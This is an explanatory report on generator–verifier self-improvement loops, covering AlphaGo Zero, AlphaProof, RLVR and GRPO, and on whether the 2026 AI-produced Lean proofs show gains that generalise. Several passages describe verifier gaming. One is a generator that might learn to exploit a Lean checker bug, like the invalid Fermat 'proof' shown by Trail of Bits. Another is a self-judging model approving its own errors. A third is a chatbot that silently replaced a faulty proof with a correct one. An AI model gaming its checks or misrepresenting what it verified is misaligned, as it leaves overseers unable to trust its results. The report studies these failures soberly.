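# Generator–verifier self-improvement loops and whether their gains generalise beyond benchmarks

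## The claim and the evidence that could support it

A generator–verifier loop improves an AI system using the system's own output. One model, the generator, produces candidate answers, proofs, programs or actions. A verifier, which can be anything from the rules of a game to a second model, judges them. These judgments are used to select the best candidate or to train a better generator. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against itself, uses such a loop, as does much of the recent training of large language models on mathematics and code. Some researchers expect these loops to keep producing new abilities more or less indefinitely, since they need little new human data. Others think the loops mostly make a model more reliable at what it could already do.

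### One round of the loop

Suppose a language model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a verifier checks them and accepts three. The developers discard the other five, do the same for a few thousand more problems, and train the model on the accepted solutions. This training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that similar solutions become more probable. The new model then writes eight solutions to each problem in the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

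Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran almost exactly this loop on a single graphics card. The tasks come from a small language for rewriting strings such as names, dates and email addresses. The generator, a model with 4 billion parameters, sees two examples of an input and its output and proposes eight programs that might turn one into the other. An interpreter runs the programs, and those that also give the right output on examples the generator never saw become training data for the next generator. Making tasks is very easy, because one can write a random program, run it and record the output, but working out the program from the examples is hard.

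Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write the distribution of accepted solutions as

$$\pi_{\text{acc}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator answers problem $x$ with $y$, and $a$ is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it doesn't. Most of the dispute about these loops is already visible here. The filter multiplies, so it can't produce a solution that the generator had no chance of writing. If the loop is to add anything, either rare successes must become common enough for the next round to build on them, or training on some problems must change how the model handles others.

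Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also trains on the rejected solutions. A program checks each answer and returns a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training weights each answer by its reward minus a baseline. If three of the eight attempts are right and the baseline is the average reward, 3/8, each correct solution gets a weight of 5/8 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets a weight of -3/8 and becomes less likely. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

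Filtering and RLVR are both training loops, in which the verifier's verdicts change the generator's weights. In a search loop, the weights stay fixed and the verdicts only select or revise candidates. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python. The best version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem and unit tests (small programs that check the output on chosen inputs) to select among them, the same model solved 77.5% without further training. It solved only 44.5% when the selected attempt was instead the one to which the model itself gave the highest average probability per token.

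A search loop can also revise its drafts. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the verifier is a critic that gives the generator a written diagnosis of its draft and a repair instruction, and the generator returns a new draft. Other loops fall between search and training. The loop in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) leaves the acting model's weights unchanged but accumulates a library of skills and notes across rounds, and goes back to the best earlier library if the new one brings at least two fewer successes. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count both training and search as self-improvement, even with an external verifier, provided people don't correct the process as it runs. That is a broad use of "self", so the word alone gives readers very little information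 about where the improvement came from.

### Counting attempts

The Codex figures show why a score means little until one knows how many attempts stand behind it. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary score with a single attempt, and the 77.5% above is a pass@100. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues draw $n \geq k$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average

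$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With eight solutions of which three are right, pass@1 is 3/8, or 37.5%, and pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, about 93%. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − (5/8)⁴, gives 85%. It comes out too low on average.)

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k at large $k$ is closer to a measure of which problems it can solve at all. In Strozzi's experiment, the trained model beat the base model at pass@8 but lost to it at pass@64 in all four training runs. This pattern is characteristic of sharpening, in which training moves probability towards good answers the model could already produce. Four runs of a small model in a toy language don't settle much, but the comparison is the right one to make. Its weakness is that guessing can produce high scores at large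 $k$. Ten coin flips will include the right answer to a yes/no question 99.9% of the time, so pass@k is evidence of what a model can solve only where a lucky guess is unlikely.

### What the verifier brings in

Verifiers differ in how often they are wrong and in what information they have that the generator lacks. The table lists them roughly from exact to unreliable.

| Verifier | What it brings in from outside | How it goes wrong |
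|---|---|---|
| Game rules | The rules, and with them the result of every finished game | Hardly ever |
| Proof checker | The rules of a formal logic | The formal statement may not say what its author meant |
| Unit tests | The results of running the program | Wrong programs can pass if the tests are too few |
| Answer key | The correct final answers | Bad reasoning can land on the right answer |
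| Trained model, held fixed | Human grades or preferences, in compressed form | It has errors that a generator can learn to exploit |
| The generator itself | Nothing | It approves its own consistent mistakes |

A verifier can be exact and still test too little. Strozzi's interpreter always determines correctly whether a program passes the examples it is given. But when it was given only the two visible examples, 59.4% of tasks had at least one program that passed, and only 46.7% had one that was also correct on the hidden examples. So on roughly one task in eight, every program that passed was wrong.

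The entries at the bottom of the table have a different problem. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trains a model on problems and answers that the model generated itself, and acknowledges that the model's check on those answers measures self-consistency rather than correctness, so consistent errors still enter the training data. Li and colleagues describe a worse case from their own ongoing work. They had a judge model infer its own grading criteria, then repeatedly trained it on its own earlier verdicts. It graded the same responses each round but accepted fewer each time, until it rejected nearly all of them. They give no numbers, so this is an anecdote, but it illustrates their broader point that an imperfect judge can still be useful if it stays fixed. A judge that changes along with the generator no longer provides an outside check.

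### The hope and the doubt

The hope rests on a familiar asymmetry. Checking a filled-in sudoku takes a minute and filling one in takes much longer. If a model is better at judging answers than at producing them, its judgments can pull its production upward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) puts this as a condition: there is a positive generation–verification gap when the answer a verifier selects from $n$ candidates is right more often than a single answer from the generator. (Whether real models have such a gap when they judge themselves is a matter of measurement, which *Mind the Gap* (2024) carried out across model sizes.)

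The doubt is that a closed loop, one whose tasks, answers and verdicts all come from the model after the start, has nothing new to learn from. Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $X$ be the truth about the task, $Z_t$ the model after round $t$, and $D_t$ the data that the model generates. In a closed loop the truth can affect the data only by way of the model, which gives the chain $X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then says that

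$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \leq I(X; Z_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. So the model's information about the task can stay level or fall. An outside signal $S$, such as a test result, loosens the bound by exactly what it adds:

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \leq I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

The theorem is correct, but it bounds only the information in the weights, and a score also depends on how well the model uses that information. If a model gives the right answer to each problem 40% of the time and spreads its other answers thinly over many wrong values, the most common answer in a hundred attempts will nearly always be right. Training on those majority answers could raise pass@1 from 40% to nearly 100% without any outside information.

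Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object to measuring learning with classical information theory. It assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of Go already contain perfect play, so by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They propose epiplexity instead, which is roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. By this measure, computation alone can create something to learn, because playing games exposes patterns that the learner could never have derived from the rules. They add that epiplexity does not guarantee performance on any particular new task. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, accept this account but still think that a loop without outside material will run out of new things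 to learn, because everything it generates reworks the same pre-trained weights.

Theory therefore allows a closed loop to improve but doesn't guarantee that the improvement will generalise or continue. Only experiments can show whether it does, and they differ widely in how broad a claim they can support.

### A ladder of claims

The most modest claim is that the loop raises the score on the task it trained on. A result from Strozzi's experiment supports this claim but no larger one. On new tasks of the same length as the training tasks, the share that the generator solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points after the first round of self-training and by another 2.3 after the second.

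Even here it's easy to be fooled. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens when a loop tries 99 changes, none of which does anything, and keeps a change whenever the score on a development set beats the current best. If the noise in each score is independent, the loop will accept about four useless changes, and the final score will exceed the starting one by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. With noise of two points, that's a gain of five points from nothing. Real loops reuse the same test problems, so their errors aren't independent and the figure is only a reference point. The remedy is a set of problems that played no part in choosing anything. Among 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% had one, and only 22% checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole loop. (In a random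 sample that a person coded independently, with a third reader settling disagreements, the shares were lower still: 45% and 14%.)

Easy-to-hard generalisation means better results on harder instances of the same type of task. Strozzi also tested on programs with up to four building blocks, one more than in training, and found gains of 3.2 and 3.9 points in the two rounds. The language, puzzle format and verifier were the same, so the result is not evidence about other kinds of work.

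Transfer means that the model improves on a type of task that was absent from training. If the string-program model also got better at logic puzzles, and a control copy trained in the same loop with shuffled verdicts did not, that would be evidence of transfer. Without the control, the gain might come from practice at producing tidy answers. Even with it, a single before-and-after comparison would not show that the model had become better at learning new tasks.

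A claim of lifelong learning is about a sequence of tasks. Suppose a model learns string programs, then spreadsheet formulas, then database queries, and so on through ten task types. If it learns the tenth from fewer examples than a fresh copy needs, and can still do the first, it has kept and used its earlier skills. Several measures exist for this, but all of them apply to a finite list of tasks that somebody drew up.

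Open-ended improvement keeps producing new, learnable abilities without a fixed end point. Rising performance is poor evidence for it, because performance can later fall. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. R-Zero is a loop in which one part of the system poses problems and another solves them. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked in round 4 and later declined, so a run stopped at round 4 would have looked as if it were still improving.

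### What open-endedness requires

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer the most precise definition of the top rung. A system produces a sequence of outputs, and an observer tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting output $T$ after seeing the outputs up to time $t$. The system is novel if, however far ahead one looks, something harder to predict lies further on:

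$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the statistics of static and then has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it fails on learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

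Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness does not require breadth. They count AlphaGo as open-ended, even though it only played Go, because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that the players could then learn from. They class language models trained on a fixed dataset as general but not open-ended. To justify the strongest claim on the ladder, a loop would have to meet their definition and also show transfer.

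A benchmark score can't establish that a system is open-ended. The benchmark's problems are fixed in advance, so the score has a ceiling. A system could reach 100% and never produce anything new again, or keep making discoveries outside the benchmark while its score stays flat for years. The definition of open-endedness concerns the whole sequence of outputs and how well an observer can predict them, and a score measures neither. A direct test would record the observer's predictions at several dates and compare them with what the system did later, though the result would cover only the period of observation. Hughes and colleagues similarly limit their claim about AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. They call it open-ended with a horizon of about one month, because its new abilities began to level off after that.

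## Go and formal mathematics: loops with an exact referee

The board game Go offers about the best conditions a generator–verifier loop could have. The rules determine the winner of every finished game without error, a large computer can play more than a million games a day, and the games supply new positions to learn from. Formal mathematics, in which a program checks every step of a proof, comes close. If a loop's gains are narrow even in these domains, a faulty verifier is unlikely to be the cause.

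### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, started from random play and used no human games. Its generator is a neural network that takes a board position $s$ and returns a probability for each possible move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

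The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every step of the line, the search picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, $Q$ is the average of the network's estimates $v$ for the positions the move led to, and $c$ is a constant. At first the second term dominates, so the search favours moves with high $P$. As $N$ grows, that term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on $Q$. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates $Q$ for every move along the way.

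Suppose that, early in a game, the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search looks at A first, finds that the replies lead to poor positions, and ends up spending 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on B. The search's own move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, are proportional to these counts, so B now has 62.5%. The program draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the same network does the same for the other side, and the game goes on until the rules determine a winner. Every position in the game then gets a label $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

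$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The next search then starts from better recommendations, so the same 1,600 simulations produce even better moves.

This gives a richer signal than filtering whole solutions does, because AlphaGo Zero gets a correction for every move, including the good moves in games it lost. The program also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. Every legal move then has some chance of being tried, so the search can still find a good move to which the network gave almost no probability.

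After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version. (A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four.) Silver and colleagues also rated the network when it played without search, and it scored 3,055. That is roughly the level of the first AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion. Training therefore made the network a strong player even without search, but searching during play added more than 2,000 points.

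AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* that it played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then among the strongest programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It's impressive that the method worked under three sets of rules, but DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game. No network got better at one game by learning another, so the result isn't transfer as this report uses the term.

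### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained with a refined version of AlphaZero's method, and with search it plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. Like KataGo, the opponent learned from games in which the rules determined the winner. Its training differed from ordinary self-play mainly in that its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

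The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, far more than it normally uses, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary wins with a trick rather than by playing Go well. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo's own stones have formed. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of his games without help from a computer.

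KataGo's training games were all scored correctly, but the rules of Go can only be used to score games that are played. A program that learns from self-play trains on the positions its own style of play produces. If these rarely include large rings, the program can still misjudge rings after millions of games. Extra search is a weak remedy because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

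The natural response is to add such positions to the training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this and two other defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. KataGo's developers had already added hand-made ring positions to its training, and a new adversary beat the resulting program in 91% of games. The researchers then alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, after which a new adversary still won 81% of games. They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how the original network processes the board, but an adversary still won 78% of games. Some of the defences worked well against known attacks, but none reliably stopped new ones, most of which were again variations on the ring.

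KataGo will still beat any human who doesn't know how to exploit it. But the attacks show that superhuman average strength doesn't guarantee competence in every position, even in a game with fixed rules, perfect verdicts and ample practice.

### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. To prove something, a user states the goal and then types commands called tactics. One tactic might replace an even number $n$ by $2k$, and another might start a proof by induction. Lean either rejects each tactic or displays what remains to be proved. Once nothing remains, a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

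AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's explores sequences of tactics. The system loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher, and the network trains on the proofs and disproofs that the search finds.

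A Go program generates its own positions through self-play, but a theorem prover has to be given statements to prove, and people have written few of those in Lean. DeepMind therefore had a version of its Gemini language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, usually translating each problem in many different ways. Many of the translations must have been wrong, but this matters less in training than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, and Lean correctly checks any proof or disproof it finds, even if the translation was wrong.

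If a problem in the test were mistranslated, the system would solve a different problem from the one set. So for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, experts wrote the problems in Lean by hand.

AlphaProof then ran its ordinary training loop on the target problem and a very large number of variants written by a language model, some simpler, some more general and some merely similar. Solving the easier variants changed the weights so that the system could solve the harder ones. On DeepMind's own collection of formalised olympiad problems, this raised the share solved by about 15 percentage points compared with a long tree search with fixed weights.

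AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five of more than 600 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas AlphaProof took up to three days on one problem.

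The problems were new, so AlphaProof can't have memorised the solutions. Its results are good evidence of easy-to-hard generalisation from a loop whose parts are public, but weaker evidence of a lasting gain in general ability, because training on variants prepares the system for one problem at a time.

### Open problems

Open problems are a better test than olympiad problems because they have no known solution that could leak, provided that they really are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. The website that lists these problems had marked them "open" only because its owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution. Genuine results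 soon followed. According to Lean's website, by January 2026 people and AI systems working together had produced formal proofs for Erdős problems that had been open.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. One of the six unsolved problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time.

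OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that a fluid's speed can blow up. A group of around 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Another group of nearly 100 agents had already settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI's staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The staff also moved agents from other problems and passed useful ideas between groups. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version of the proof.

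Mathematicians disagree about whether this is the problem they wanted solved. OpenAI's solution applies a smooth external force to the fluid, which the official wording allows. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) describes the proof as eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that blow-up also occurs with no force. Nobody outside their team had checked it two days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Their proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted.

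### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI published its proof as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match.

They begin with a much simpler case, the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. This is true because the polynomial equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that used the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof with the correct factors. Lean rightly accepted this proof, but anyone who took that as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

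One mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an estimate for $N^{-1}F$, the function one gets by undoing a certain derivative $N$ of a function $F$. To control the first $m$ derivatives of the result, the paper uses $m+4$ derivatives of $F$:

$$\lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_{C^m} \leq C_m \lVert F \rVert_{C^{m+4}}$$

The corresponding Lean code needs $m+5$. Both arguments break $F$ into waves and add up their contributions, and controlling more derivatives makes the high-frequency contributions shrink faster. In the paper, it is enough for them to shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while the Lean code uses the inverse fourth power. The Lean version therefore assumes more about $F$ and proves a weaker estimate. The code and the paper also bound the effect of pressure by different inequalities, which they reach by different arguments.

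This does not imply that the theorem is false, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported in October that OpenAI had confirmed the mismatch.

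Lean's check therefore covers the theorem and the code, but the paper still needs ordinary review, which is slow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (September 2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. By early December, people had still not verified it with the confidence they had in a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report.

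A training loop that rewards Lean proofs has the same blind spot. It can make a model very good at producing code that Lean accepts without making its explanations any more faithful. (Some developers train separate graders for written proofs, which is a harder kind of verification.)

### The exponential time hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October OpenAI announced further results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of papers rely on. The hypothesis concerns a standard puzzle called 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, with at most three variables in each condition. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. Better methods reduce the base of the exponential, but the hypothesis holds that there is a limit: for some constant $\delta > 0$, no algorithm solves every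 case in $O(2^{\delta n})$ steps.

OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm that would beat any such limit, and Anthropic announced its own disproof on the same day. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it, told AFP (2026) that they are helping to organise an independent review. At the end of October, researchers had not yet independently verified either proof, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

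Here too the formal version differs from the written one. *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, reports that the Lean code for OpenAI's result proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Reviewers must therefore spend much of their effort checking definitions. If the Lean statement defines an algorithm and its running time in the usual way, the weaker bound is enough, regardless of any problems in the paper. Two companies reached the same conclusion, which is some reassurance but can't replace this check.

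The other major claim that day concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces of physics. A solution to the prize problem must show that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. OpenAI claims only the first part. Mint reported that a committee of five external physicists convened by OpenAI declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the about one million lines of Lean code correspond to the problem. The physicists also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which was still unreleased at the time of the report.

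This confirmation is more fragile than it may seem, because Lean can check a million lines of proof but not whether the definitions at the top describe Yang–Mills theory as physicists understand it. Five people chosen by the company made that judgment. They may well be right, and others can inspect the published code, but the review of this result is narrower than a journal's would be.

### What it takes to trust a Lean proof

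On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They checked four things. The formal statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it long before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the exported proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

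The last precaution is reasonable. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that a bug in Lean let an invalid proof of the theorem pass. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since patched it. A mathematician is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but a generator rewarded whenever Lean accepts its output might well find one, and training would then make the exploit more common. A proof checker therefore counts as an exact verifier only if people keep checking it for bugs.

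The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules predate modern AI, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, which cited the BBC.

### What produced the proofs

These results are clearly more than benchmark scores, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat what they have read. Nobody had a solution to the Riemann hypothesis that could have leaked into a training set, and a proof of millions of lines can't be a lucky guess.

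Whether generator–verifier training produced these results is much less clear. For AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof, DeepMind published the tasks, the rewards and the way the verdicts changed the weights. OpenAI gives the number of agents, hours and output tokens (about 130 billion) for its Navier–Stokes run, but discloses little about the model's training beyond the fact that it began on 28 August and was still going on. OpenAI doesn't describe the training problems or the verifier, or say how much of the training, if any, used verdicts. The exponential time and Yang–Mills results also come from unreleased OpenAI models, and Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, so outsiders can't test the models either.

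All these models may well have learned from feedback from Lean or another checker. Such training is common, and AlphaProof shows what it can do. But a larger model, better data or a longer search could each have produced the improvement, and the published accounts don't show how much each contributed.

Take search first. Suppose that a single agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

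$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, so they weren't independent, and the numbers are only an illustration. Still, success on this scale resembles pass@k at a very large $k$ and is compatible with a model whose training only sharpened what it could already do. An exact verifier makes such a search worthwhile because a program can pick out one correct proof among thousands of wrong ones. In OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run, however, Lean appears only after the agents had their solution. OpenAI has not made public how the agents judged their ideas during the 88 hours. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so even OpenAI would find it hard to separate the effects of search and training.

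Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 is a better-documented case of agents working with Lean. According to Anthropic, Claude agents wrote intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them over eleven days, and the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line goal. But Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had an existing proof to work from.

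Human work also went into the results on open problems. NPR reported that mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes for years and could sense that they were getting close to an answer. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished work on a related problem, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. He knows of no similar groundwork for the mass gap, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then supplied key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand.

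These proofs are therefore poor evidence for a loop that improves without new human material. They are no less new for that, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work.

The 2026 proofs also fit awkwardly with the learnability condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Go players could learn from AlphaGo's moves, but mathematicians have so far learned much less from these proofs. Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge wrote that his code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. Mathematicians may learn more as people rewrite the proofs. A future model trained on the Lean code might also learn from it sooner than people do, and the sequence would then be learnable for the model as observer but not yet for people.

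## Training against answer keys and unit tests

Lean can only check mathematics that somebody has written in Lean, so developers usually train reasoning models with verifiers that need less work: answer keys for mathematics and unit tests for code. Neither checks the reasoning behind the answer. Many of the resulting models and their base models are public, so outsiders can measure what the training changed. They can't do this for the systems behind the 2026 proofs. They still disagree about whether the training adds new skills, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question unresolved.

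### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

An early form of the loop is *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. A model sees a few worked examples and then writes out its reasoning for many problems. If it gets one wrong, it receives the correct answer and has to write reasoning that leads to it. The researchers fine-tune the model on the reasoning that ended in correct answers, then repeat the process. This only works if the model does better than chance at the start, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic. On yes/no questions, half of all guesses are right, so a lot of bad reasoning ends up in the training data.

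The Chinese company DeepSeek did without the worked examples. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how it trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, with no human-written solutions in between. The model answers each question 16 times. A program gives every answer a reward $r_i$, which depends on whether the final result is right and whether the answer follows the required format. The weight of each answer in training, called its advantage, is again its reward minus the average, now divided by the standard deviation:

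$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Without the format reward, a single right answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If eight are right, each right answer gets 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes a rare success count for much more than a common one.

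Training then changes the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clipping removes any incentive to push that ratio further once it has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It is cheaper than its predecessor because the group's average serves as the baseline, so there is no need for a second network to estimate how well the model should have done.

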